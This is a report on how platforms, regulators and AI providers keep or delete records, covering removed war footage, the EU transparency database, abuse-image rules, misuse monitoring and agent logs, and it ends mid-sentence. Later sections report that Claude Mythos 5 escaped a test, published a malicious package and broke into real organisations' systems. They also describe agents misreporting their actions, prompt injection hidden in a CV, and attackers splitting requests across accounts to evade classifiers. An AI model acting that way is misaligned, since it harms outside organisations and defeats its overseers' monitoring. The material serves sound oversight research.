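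A rule that made platforms keep what they remove would not save material that uploaders delete themselves. The American-led coalition in Iraq posted a video of an air strike on what it called a car-bomb factory. The buildings were the homes of two brothers, and the strike killed four members of their family. The coalition took the video down after a journalist asked about it, and it survived because journalists had made a copy.

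### Evidence lockers

Human Rights Watch wanted an independent organisation to store removed posts that might be evidence of serious crimes. It pointed to a forthcoming report from the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, *Digital Lockers*, which compared five models for such an archive. Al Majalla's *Big Tech Can Help Bring War Criminals to Justice* describes these "evidence lockers" as repositories separate from the platforms.

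In most countries, the police can obtain removed posts with a warrant or court order. International investigators have no such powers, and Human Rights Watch knew of no case in which a company had shown journalists or campaigners a removed post without putting it back online.

Even when a platform keeps removed material, investigators may have trouble getting access to it, as Facebook's records from Myanmar show. In 2018 Facebook took down hundreds of pages and accounts while trying to stop the incitement of violence there, and preserved their contents. The Gambia, which had accused Myanmar of genocide at the International Court of Justice, asked an American court in June 2020 to make Facebook hand over material from Myanmar officials. Facebook objected that the Stored Communications Act, an American privacy law, forbade it to disclose users' communications. That August, Facebook announced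 that it had lawfully given preserved data to the United Nations' investigators for Myanmar.

Practice Source's *Advancing Justice with Digital Evidence* (2021) describes how the Berkeley centre and the UN Human Rights Office have since launched the Berkeley Protocol, a set of international standards for using online content in investigations. The protocol covers how to handle a video but doesn't provide an archive. In August 2021, four organisations were still asking platforms to preserve evidence of abuses in Afghanistan, according to Human Rights Watch's *Human Rights Groups Call on Social Media Platforms to Preserve Evidence* (2021). *War crimes evidence deleted*, a later article in the student magazine Pi Media, said that the platforms had not created a repository. Preserving the material seems to fall largely to archives like Mnemonic's, which can save only what they find before it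 is removed.

### Billions of statements without a post

The EU has built a public record of removals that leaves out the removed material. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms must give users a statement of reasons when they restrict a post, and must send a version without personal data to a public database. The front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* lists 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms in 180 days, or about 21 million a day. It classes 43% of the decisions as fully automated. That percentage is a poor guide to social media, because online marketplaces submit most of the statements. Google Shopping alone delists hundreds of millions of products a month, according to Kieran Maynard's *DSA Transparency Database*.

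A statement has 35 fields. They cover the type of content, the restriction and how long it lasts, the rule the platform applied, the facts it relied on, and whether software detected the content or made the decision. According to *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026), the platform also picks one of 17 categories, three of which are catch-alls. The most common category in the database is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions".

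Nothing in a statement links it to a particular post or user. The statement for the Yemen video might have recorded a violent video that software detected and removed for breaking the platform's terms. A real recruitment video for an armed group could produce the same entries. A reader with a million such statements could count the removals but not tell which were mistakes.

The free-text fields could help, but platforms make little use of them. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) examined one statement from each of 25 platforms. In 18, no free text explained why the item broke the rule. One platform had filled the compulsory field for facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". Another admitted that it had copied a date from elsewhere in the form so that the statement would upload. The sample is small, and Brandes used a language model to code it, then checked the coding. Brandes also wrote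 a false decision record that changed a dissenting vote to a vote in favour. It passed every automatic check, so exposing such a record requires other evidence.

The platforms' own periodic reports are one source of other evidence. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared them with 630 million statements from the eight largest social media platforms in the second half of 2025. The two sources should agree on how often a platform acted on its own initiative against breaches of its terms:

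| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

The sources also conflict on automation. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their statements as fully automated. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had already noted the same mismatch, so the standard templates that the Commission introduced in July 2025 did not fix it. X marked nearly all its decisions as made without automation, although it supposedly made them on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible.

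Even consistent statements might not answer people's questions. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.58 billion statements from the months around the 2024 European elections. Several platforms had described special measures for the elections, but the statements showed no significant change in moderation. The researchers could not tell whether the platforms had changed their moderation little or the database's structure had hidden the changes.

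The European Commission also deletes statements from its database. Under its *Data Retention Policy* (2024), statements are searchable for 180 days, and the daily files can be downloaded for 540 days before they go into cold storage. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the policy reduces the computing load. Privacy would be a weak reason for it, since the statements are supposed to contain no personal data.

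### How an outsider could check removals

Platforms must also publish error rates for their automated moderation. In the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected, Facebook reports an accuracy of 100%, a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%. The accuracy figure is nearly worthless, because almost all posts are harmless, so a system that never flagged anything would score almost as well. Recall is the share of violating posts that the software catches, so Facebook's catches about half of what it should. YouTube reports a recall of 0.15% for users' content, so low that YouTube may be calculating something else.

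At a precision of 96%, 100 million automated removals would include 4 million mistakes. Nobody can check the 96% from the statements of reasons, but a reviewer who could see a random sample of 1,500 removed posts could normally measure an error rate of about 4% to within one percentage point. A platform could keep such a sample for outside reviewers, use a cryptographic commitment to prove it was chosen at random, and delete everything else on its usual schedule.

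Keeping a sample of 1,500 posts out of 100 million would measure errors but would not preserve evidence of war crimes. The sample would almost certainly miss a particular video from Yemen. Even a sample meant to show how often platforms wrongly remove war footage would have to draw on violent videos from conflict zones, in local languages.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act allows vetted researchers to request non-public data from the largest platforms, which might include removed posts with their scores and reviewers' notes. But Trujillo and colleagues describe substantial barriers to using it. A right to request data also doesn't oblige a platform to have kept it, so researchers would need to agree on a sample before the posts were deleted.

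Users can also take a removal to an independent dispute body. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies have reviewed more than 1,800 cases about major platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. People tend to pursue the cases they expect to win, so this figure is far from an error rate for all removals. The person who filmed an air strike may also be unable to dispute the video's removal because they are dead, in hiding or locked out of the account.

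### Material that few people should keep

There is a strong case for deletion here, because removed posts often show people suffering. The family of a man in an execution video may not want any archive to keep it. The statement on Afghanistan asked platforms to protect the privacy and security of vulnerable people as well as preserve evidence, since a video that proves an abuse may also reveal a witness's identity to the perpetrators. A central store of such videos would be an obvious target for thieves and hostile governments.

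The case for deletion is strongest for images of child sexual abuse. Victims suffer again when people share the images, which may have been circulating for years. Most people and organisations cannot lawfully possess them, so no equivalent of Mnemonic could collect them. A platform can keep a hash to block further copies, but the image itself has to go to a few authorised bodies.

In the United States, companies must report such material when they learn of it, but they have no duty to scan for it. Reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private non-profit. A company that files a report must preserve its contents. The *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) extended the preservation period from 90 days to one year and lets companies keep the contents for longer to combat child exploitation. NCMEC may hold the material indefinitely.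 Contractors that store it for NCMEC must minimise the number of staff with access, encrypt the files and undergo an independent security audit every year.

The EU's rules on scanning private messages lapsed on 3 April 2026, after the European Parliament had rejected an extension. Europol's director had expressed grave concerns about this, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*. The EU published a new temporary regulation in its official journal on 28 July, according to Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026), a Norwegian page that tracks the law. The regulation allows companies to scan voluntarily until 3 April 2028, while negotiations on a permanent law continue. It does not cover services with end-to-end encryption, such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*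 (2026).

The regulation's text, published by the Council of the European Union (2026), requires immediate deletion when a scan finds nothing suspicious. A company may store suspected abuse material for at most 12 months after identifying it, and only for listed purposes such as reporting it, creating a hash or letting the user challenge the decision. The American rule requires storage for at least a year after the company files its report. A company that took three days to report would therefore, on paper, have to keep the file for three days longer than the EU allows.

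A person must confirm any suspected grooming or previously unknown image before the company reports it. If the reviewer sees that a flagged picture is an innocent family photograph of a child in the bath, the company has no reason to keep it. The company's annual report must give the number of false positives, but an outsider could not look at the pictures behind that number. This loss is reasonable, since few parents would want a company to collect their photographs to document its mistakes. The required report has no figure for the abuse the software missed.

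Seeded tests could fill part of this gap. An auditor could add the hash of a harmless test picture to the list, send the picture through the service and check whether the system flags it. Testing a classifier that looks for unknown images is harder because it requires real examples, so only a body that may lawfully hold them could run the test.

### Who may open the stored material

| Scheme | What it stores | For how long | Who may open it |
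|---|---|---|---|
| Platform's copy of a removed post | The post and account data | Varies, often unpublished | Platform staff, and police with a legal order |
| Syrian and Yemeni Archives | Public posts saved in time | No fixed limit | Mnemonic, and investigators it works with |
| Proposed evidence locker | Removed posts that may prove serious crimes | Undecided | The independent body and approved investigators |
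| EU statements of reasons | Facts about the decision, without the post | 540 days for download | Anyone |
| Reported abuse material, US | The reported content | At least a year at the company, indefinitely at NCMEC | A few company staff, NCMEC and law enforcement |
| Suspected abuse material, EU | Content and related data | At most 12 months | The company, authorities and child protection organisations |

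The one record that leaves out the content is public. Where schemes keep the content, they mostly give access to people looking for offenders, and they give no regular access to anyone whose job is to find the software's mistakes. Vetted researchers with a random sample could do that job for ordinary removed posts, but an authorised body would have to do it for abuse images. The permanent EU law could create such a body. Digital Watch's *EU moves forward on new online child protection rules* reports that the Council's version includes an EU Centre that would process companies' reports and maintain a database of indicators. If the final law also lets the centre hold the images, the centre could test the companies' classifiers without anyone else keeping a copy.

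## Whether AI providers can detect misuse without storing conversations

AI providers screen private conversations, whereas social media companies mostly screen material users meant others to see. These conversations may contain a patient's records, a client's legal problem or a bank's unpublished accounts. The AI providers' software looks for signs that somebody is using a model for serious harm, such as a cyberattack, but nearly everything it screens is harmless.

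Many business customers therefore want zero data retention, a provider's commitment not to store their prompts and responses after processing them. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI also promises that its staff cannot review this content and that it does not train its models on the content unless the customer agrees. Customers need approval to get these terms. For other customers who connect their own software to its models, OpenAI by default keeps logs for up to 30 days, which may include prompts, responses and safety classifier results.

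Zero data retention agreements have exceptions. If software flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps it for manual review whatever the customer's terms. OpenAI may also keep encrypted intermediate data from a prompt on the processor's local storage for up to 24 hours, so the model does not have to process the same text again. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers under these agreements, but not normally the conversations.

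### From the June rule to the November beta

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of conversations with its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has more safeguards and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos. *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* sets out the rule, which ended zero data retention for these models but not for older ones. The rule did not affect consumer subscribers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept.

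Anthropic argued that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of variations of a request that the model refuses, hoping that one will get through. A spying or extortion campaign may consist of many small tasks that each look like ordinary technical work. A classifier that checks each request separately and keeps no record of it may flag none of them.

Business customers objected to the retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that Microsoft had restricted its own staff's use of the models and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them. Willing attributes this partly to the GDPR, which is probably too strong, since the regulation sets no fixed limit that 30 days would exceed. The practical difficulties customers described to Anthropic are more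 convincing. A bank that lets another company hold its data has to notify its own customers, change contracts and audit the storage. Only people with the right clearance may read some material, such as privileged legal documents.

Anthropic had expected the rule to be unpopular. In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, it acknowledged a risk to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", but called retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

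OpenAI did not follow Anthropic. On 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across requests while preserving zero data retention. The Wall Street Journal saw this as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. The two companies agreed that misuse spread across separate conversations is a danger. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another.

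Thirteen days later, on 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which customers store the records themselves. The work had started earlier, although the timing makes it look like a response to OpenAI. Eight members of a security group for large American financial institutions had spent months on the design with Anthropic, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

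OpenAI began phasing in its system on 22 September. Anthropic opened a public beta of its own system in late November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*). The June rule remains the default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models that the rule applies to, including Claude Fable 5.2, added on 9 November.

While customers wait for the new system, Anthropic lets eligible ones use the Fable models with zero data retention for internal business applications. Classifiers still check each request as it arrives, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement. These customers are presumably less likely than strangers to attack anyone, but one of Anthropic's arguments for retention was that criminals steal the login credentials of legitimate businesses. Anthropic called retention essential in August, but evidently thought it could do without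 it for some customers for a few months.

### How the three designs work

Under the June rule, Anthropic's software scans the stored conversations and flags those that suggest serious harm. A small group of approved reviewers can open a flagged conversation, but their tools prevent them from copying or exporting it. Employees cannot open other conversations unless the customer asks for a review in writing. Anthropic logs each time a reviewer opens a conversation, and reviewers cannot alter the log. Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. For customers who use the models through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, the data already stayed in that cloud environment.

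Private Safety Processing stores less data. According to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a summary of OpenAI's technical guide by the consultancy Convective, a classifier checks each request. If the classifier refers a request for further analysis, or the system samples it, the software encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index of where the record is, but no copy.

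OpenAI's software can then examine related records together. If it finds a likely threat, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI's staff use the category and severity to decide whether to act against the account, without seeing the conversation. A customer who wants to appeal can send them the conversation.

If customers manage their own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone can't open a record. But the monitoring software has to read the text to analyse it, so the system must decrypt the record at some point. OpenAI promises that no employee will read the conversation. To check this, a customer would need to know what software was running, which trusted hardware could help establish.

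The terms also let OpenAI withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models after telling them in writing, so a customer who has it today is not guaranteed it for the next model. In one form of withdrawal, OpenAI keeps encrypted logs on its own servers, and its staff do not read them unless the law requires it. In another, which it reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, staff may read whatever the classifiers flag.

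With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can keep conversations in their own cloud account, under their own keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that software reads a rolling window of this traffic, looking for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a company using the system may have chosen only one of them.

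An alert is a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team collects from the customer's storage. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that a case contains no prompts or responses. Once a conversation has reached the customer's storage, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy, and their staff cannot review it there. On Amazon Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, the cloud company rather than Anthropic runs the monitoring.

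| | Anthropic's June rule | Private Safety Processing with zero data retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with all options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations stored | All | Those the classifier refers, plus a sample | All traffic in the monitoring window |
| Location | Anthropic, or the cloud environment the customer uses | Customer's storage | Customer's storage |
| Keys | Anthropic's, with customer keys as an option | Customer's key can be required as well as OpenAI's | Customer's |
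| Who gets the alert | Anthropic's reviewers | Customer in full, OpenAI in outline | Customer |
| Who can read the conversation | Approved Anthropic reviewers, if flagged | Customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it | Customer |
| Deletion | After 30 days, with exceptions | After 30 days, not earlier | Customer's own policy |

The Stack reports that Anthropic's customers will store the data under their own retention policies. If that lets a customer delete everything after two days, the software will miss any pattern that takes a week to appear.

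### A record in the customer's storage

Customer-controlled storage moves the record to the customer but doesn't eliminate it. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, made this point in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report. He argued that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information, and that zero data retention shifts investigative work to the customer. In his view, the companies differ on how much original content they need beyond the warning signals and on who should hold it.

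The number of conversations the customer has to store depends on the system's design. A company that sends 10,000 requests a day would store about 300,000 conversations if it kept them all for 30 days. If the system referred or sampled 1 request in 100 (an invented figure), the company would store about 3,000. The smaller set is safer to keep, although it would contain a high proportion of the conversations that looked suspicious.

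Storing the records with each customer instead of the provider has a security benefit, because a thief would have to break into each company separately rather than find thousands of companies' conversations in one archive. However, a small firm that has never run such an archive may protect its records less well than a large bank. A court can also order the customer to preserve the records or hand them over, as it could order the provider.

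The benefit is less clear for the people who typed the prompts, because the new designs mainly protect the company's confidentiality, which isn't always the same as its employees' privacy. An employee may have asked the company's chatbot about a medical condition, or for help with a complaint about her manager. Under the June rule, someone at Anthropic could read that conversation only if the software flagged it or her employer requested a review. Under the new designs, her employer stores the conversation and decides who has access. Many employers keep such logs anyway, so the change may be small.

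Individual subscribers have even less choice. Axios reports that OpenAI's zero data retention does not apply to its Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. Anthropic's June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use the Mythos-class models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

### Fifty weak signals

Anthropic argues that analysing each interaction separately and immediately discarding the data isn't enough. That is true if the provider discards everything, but the provider could delete the conversation and keep a number derived from it.

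In this invented example, a classifier compares how often attackers and ordinary users send a particular kind of request. It turns the comparison into a score:

score = ln(probability of the request from an attacker ÷ probability of the request from an ordinary user)

The logarithm, ln, lets the system add scores instead of multiplying ratios. A request that attackers and other users are equally likely to send gets a score of zero. One that attackers are 1.2 times as likely as other users to send gets 0.18, which is very weak evidence. The provider raises an alert when the total score reaches 6.9, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1,000.

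An attacker now sends 50 requests that each score 0.18. None comes anywhere near the threshold, so a system that forgets each request will never raise an alert. A system that keeps a running total for the account will:

| Requests so far | Score of the latest request | Running total | Combined ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 25 | 0.18 | 4.6 | 95 |
| 38 | 0.18 | 6.9 | 1,020 |
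| 50 | 0.18 | 9.1 | 9,100 |

The total crosses the threshold at the 38th request. To keep this total, the provider has to store only one number per account and could delete every prompt within seconds. Ordinary requests usually score below zero, which lowers the total. The provider could stop the total from falling below zero, so that an attacker can't offset harmful requests by sending harmless ones first.

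Because attackers are rare, most accounts with a combined ratio of 9,100 could still be innocent. If 1 account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, an account with this ratio has only about a 1 in 12 chance of belonging to one.

The calculation also assumes that each request is a separate piece of evidence. A security engineer testing her own company's defences may send 50 requests that look just like the attacker's. Her job explains them all, but each one is added to the running total as a new reason to suspect her. Innocent specialists may therefore reach high totals more often than the calculation predicts.

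An attacker can also spread requests across accounts. If somebody uses credentials stolen from ten companies and sends five requests through each, every account's total reaches only 0.9. The provider would have to notice that the same attacker is using all ten accounts, perhaps because they connect from the same place. This may be harder if each company's records are in its own storage under its own key. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explained in its announcement whether the software can combine records from different customers.

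### New tests on old conversations

The running total works only for a test that the provider chose in advance. Three weeks after the 50 requests, the provider's researchers may learn about a new method of attack and write a classifier for it. They can apply it to future requests, but the old total doesn't include features that nobody was scoring at the time. Keeping a separate total for each known type of misuse would help only with the types known at the time.

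The software can score conversations again if they still exist. The June rule makes this possible for conversations from the past 30 days. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards could also allow it if the customer still has the records and lets the software read them.

Private Safety Processing would probably do less well at this, because it stores only the requests that the original classifier referred and those in the sample. That classifier is likely to have labelled a new type of attack harmless. If the system samples 1 request in 100 and an attacker sends 50 that the classifier misses, there is about a 60% chance that none of them is stored. Sampling more requests would reduce that chance, but the customer would have to store more innocent conversations.

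A provider could also keep a short summary of each request, rather than only totals or the full conversation. Researchers could run more new tests on summaries than on totals. But a summary of a lawyer's questions may reveal who the client is and what the case is about, so customers could reasonably consider it a record of the conversation.

### Explaining an alert and clearing the innocent

A reviewer who sees only a total suspicion score of 9.1 cannot tell what produced it. If the provider also kept all 50 scores and their times, the reviewer could see whether the suspicion built up gradually or came from one busy afternoon, but not what the user had asked. Anthropic's Safety Cases also leave out prompts and responses, so the customer's security team needs its own records to find out what happened.

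Anthropic points out that a person who looks at a flag can confirm real misuse and clear false positives. In the engineer's case, the June rule would let an Anthropic reviewer read her conversations. The reviewer might well see that she was testing her own company's systems, and her employer might never hear about the flag. If Anthropic had kept only the total, the reviewer would have nothing to read, and neither the engineer nor her employer could use that number to prove her innocence.

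When the customer holds the records, her own security team can review the conversations. They probably know her job, so their review may be better than an outsider's. But OpenAI's staff may decide on enforcement from the category and severity alone. If they restrict the account, the company can appeal with evidence from its own storage, but that means giving OpenAI some of the content that zero data retention was supposed to keep from it. Discord's users faced a similar choice when they had to send in identity documents to correct a wrong age estimate.

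OpenAI would also want to know that the company had not edited the conversations before sharing them. It could check this by comparing each record with a hash made when the system first stored it.

Sending alerts to the customer works best when the customer is a victim. A bank, for example, wants to know if a criminal has stolen an employee's password, or if an AI agent has broken into a database it had no permission to use. A company that is planning an attack will ignore the alert, or learn from it what to avoid. OpenAI gets its own signal and can act on it. Anthropic's announcement describes the flags as going directly to the customer, without specifying whether Anthropic also receives them. Both companies limit these arrangements to customers they have approved, which should keep out some attackers but does not help if an approved customer turns out to be dishonest.

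### Missing error rates

Neither company's announcement includes a detection rate or a false positive rate for its new system. Both also lack an estimate of how many attacks a provider would miss if it deleted each request after checking it.

Some evidence suggests that attacks of this kind happen. Pogorelec cites a September threat report from Anthropic about an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. This supports the claim that a provider needs some memory across requests, but not the claim that it needs to keep full conversations for 30 days. A running total might or might not have caught the operation.

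Anthropic could investigate this with data it already has, because it still keeps 30 days of conversations from customers on its default terms. It could run two versions of its monitoring system on those conversations, the full system and one that stores only totals, and count the confirmed attacks that only the full system found. This count would exclude attacks that both versions missed.

Seeded tests, in which testers stage attacks spread over many sessions, would help show whether providers can detect misuse without storing conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic could both run them whatever their customers' retention terms. About 60 staged attacks on each of two screening designs would normally be enough to distinguish a detection rate of 90% from one of 70%. Real attackers may be more inventive than the testers, so the tests could overstate how much misuse a design would catch.

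Providers may now find it harder to count false alerts. Anthropic's reviewers can judge whether the software was right when they read a flagged conversation, but if only the customer reads it, the provider doesn't know whether the alert was correct. Pogorelec also reports that Anthropic does not use the stored conversations to train its classifiers, so a mistake that a customer finds will not automatically lead to a correction.

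Customers could solve much of this by reporting how many alerts they received, confirmed and dismissed each month. No conversation would have to leave their storage. The providers could then publish the share of alerts that were correct, although a customer embarrassed by an employee's behaviour might dismiss a correct alert.

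## What AI agents need to log, and for how long

AI providers monitor conversations to find out what users are doing with a model. When the model works as an agent, the organisation running it also has to find out what the model itself did, and the agent's final answer is not reliable evidence of that. An agent could end a run with "I have rejected 31 applicants who did not meet the requirements" even if it had misread half of the CVs, looked the applicants up on social media or emailed the wrong people. The model generates that sentence like any other text, and nothing guarantees that it matches the steps before it.

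Some agents never reach a final answer. In a security test that went wrong, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions and ran out of time while preparing another attack on real computers. Somebody had to read the record of those actions to learn what it had done.

### One rejection, eight fields

Suppose a recruiter asks an agent to screen applications for a warehouse job and to email the people it rejects. One applicant receives a rejection for having no forklift licence, although her licence is on the second page of her CV. A useful log would let an authorised person reconstruct how this happened:

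| Field | Entry in the log | What nobody could establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Reject anyone without a forklift licence" | Whether the recruiter or the agent chose this requirement |
| Authority | The recruiter's account, with permission to reject applicants for this job | Whether the agent had permission to reject her, and who answers for it |
| Tool call and parameters | Send email, rejection template, her address | What the agent sent, and to whom |
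| Data read | Page 1 of her CV, with a hash of the file | Whether the agent ever saw the licence |
| Result | The mail server accepted the message | Whether the action worked |
| Approval | The recruiter approved a batch of 31 rejections | Whether a person had a chance to stop it |
| Model version | The versions of the model and of the agent's standing instructions | Which other applicants the same fault may have affected |
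| Time | Email at 14:07, approval at 14:09 | Whether the approval came before the email |

In this log, the recruiter approved the rejection two minutes after the applicant received it. Without the timestamps, the approval would look like proper human oversight.

The logged result of sending an email has to come from the mail server, because an agent can report that it sent an email when it didn't. Agent Flight Recorder, the logging design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, has separate fields for the action that the model proposed and the command that the software actually ran, because a safety check can block the action or another program can change it before it runs.

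Recording who authorised an action is harder when one agent passes work to another. If the screening agent asks a second company's agent to send the emails, the second agent's log may show a valid login and a request from the first agent, but not name a recruiter. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls this the attribution gap and cites an industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems. Agent Flight Recorder deals with this by putting the hash of the first agent's request in the second agent's record.

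A complete chain of digital signatures can prove that the recruiter's key authorised the task, but not that she intended this particular email. If she told the agent to "clear the backlog", people could reasonably disagree about whether she had authorised any rejections.

### Records that disappear without tampering

An employer might assume that its log is complete because the software writes a line for every action. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a system that checks and logs what an agent does on a computer. When actions came one at a time, the log was complete. When two processes wrote to it simultaneously, it lost almost a tenth of its records without any warning:

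| Simultaneous writers | Records lost | Chance that a ten-record task is complete |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 36% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 8% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 2% |

The last column is calculated from the loss rates, assuming that each record is equally likely to be lost, independently of the others. Real losses may cluster, which would leave more tasks with complete records. But an employer whose agent screens eight applications at a time could easily have gaps in its log for nearly every case.

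Jing stopped the losses by making each process wait its turn and confirm that its record had reached the disk, which made writing a record take about 4.5 times as long. Some lines had also been damaged, and the software that read the log skipped them without reporting them, so the system needed a separate check to count them. These figures come from one program on one machine, and other systems may do much better. Any organisation can test its own system for lost records by running a known number of actions in parallel and counting the records.

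### What Agent Flight Recorder costs and catches

Agent Flight Recorder avoids this kind of loss by sending every record through a single writer, which numbers them. Software between the agent and its tools turns each tool call into a record in a fixed format. The writer links the records in a hash chain and collects them in batches, typically of 100. For each batch it builds a Merkle tree and combines the tree's root, M_t, with the result for the previous batch:

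R_t = H(M_t || R_(t−1))

The system publishes R_t on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. If someone later removes a whole batch, the next batch no longer matches the one before it. The employer and an outside vendor can also settle a dispute without having agreed beforehand whose copy to trust.

Each event took about 48 microseconds to log and 512 bytes to store, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for an ordinary text log. The slowest 1% of events took 30 milliseconds or more, because they completed a batch. Either delay would barely slow an agent that waits seconds for a model's reply. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing the results for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheap blockchain network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network.

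To test the protection, they edited, deleted and reordered records at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The ordinary log revealed none of the changes. The hash chain revealed all the reordering and nine out of ten edits and deletions, but missed changes to the final record because there is no later record to check it against. Adding the Merkle tree revealed those too. Replacing the whole log with an alternative version could be detected only with the published values.

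The fixed format may help investigators more often than the cryptography does. In one test by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the task was to find the safety check on a destructive command. A text search of the ordinary log returned 79 lines, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the right one. However, the researchers had planted the failures and written the searches themselves. Most of their data was artificial, and they used the real data, 38 events from a coding agent, only to measure speed and storage.

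In this design, an intruder can rewrite records until the system publishes the batch, which can take up to 100 seconds at one event per second. Batches of ten would reduce that to ten seconds but raise the cost to about $23 per 100,000 events.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

Many agents can create and change files. If the log is one of them, anyone who can manipulate the agent may be able to alter the log. For example, an applicant could add white text to her CV telling the agent to rank her first and then delete the log entry about it. Hiding instructions in material that the agent is only supposed to read is called prompt injection.

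*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to an untrusted computer user, who can run programs but shouldn't be able to edit the system's own records. Similarly, only the runtime, the ordinary software that calls the model and carries out its requests, should be able to write to an agent's log. The log should be kept in storage that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones.

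Pirch and colleagues attacked four popular open-source agents by sending them messages, and tampered with the logs of three. One of the three was IronClaw, whose developers had made security a main aim. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three attempts. They mostly used the recommended settings, so an expert administrator might be able to prevent some of these attacks, but many users will never change the settings.

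Even if the agent has no access to the log, the employer can still edit it. Guarding against that requires giving an outsider a copy of the hashes.

### Seven months later

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is a good example of what people can learn from old records. In these tests, a model tries to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests.

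On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped from a test, Anthropic began to review 141,006 runs. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, so the intrusions might have remained unknown if Anthropic had deleted its transcripts of the model's reasoning, its actions and their results.

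In September, Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the July search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August and found a fourth incident, from January. They then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

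A 30-day retention period would have erased the evidence from January and April long before anyone looked for it. Even six months, the minimum for agents that count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, would have been too short for the January incident. The July search missed a case even though Anthropic still had the transcript, so keeping transcripts did not guarantee that anyone would find the incidents in them.

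### Reasoning traces as evidence

The actions in the most serious incident are clear. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company and leaked the company's login credentials, which the model used to get into the company's database.

The reasoning trace records the model's reasoning, which a list of actions leaves out. Before publishing the package, the model wrote that doing so on the real internet would be an attack and was not acceptable. It then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this explanation and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the model's tendency to behave as its developers intend.

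Because it had kept the transcripts, Anthropic could test the explanation. Investigators cut the record at a chosen point, changed the evidence in front of the model and ran it again from there:

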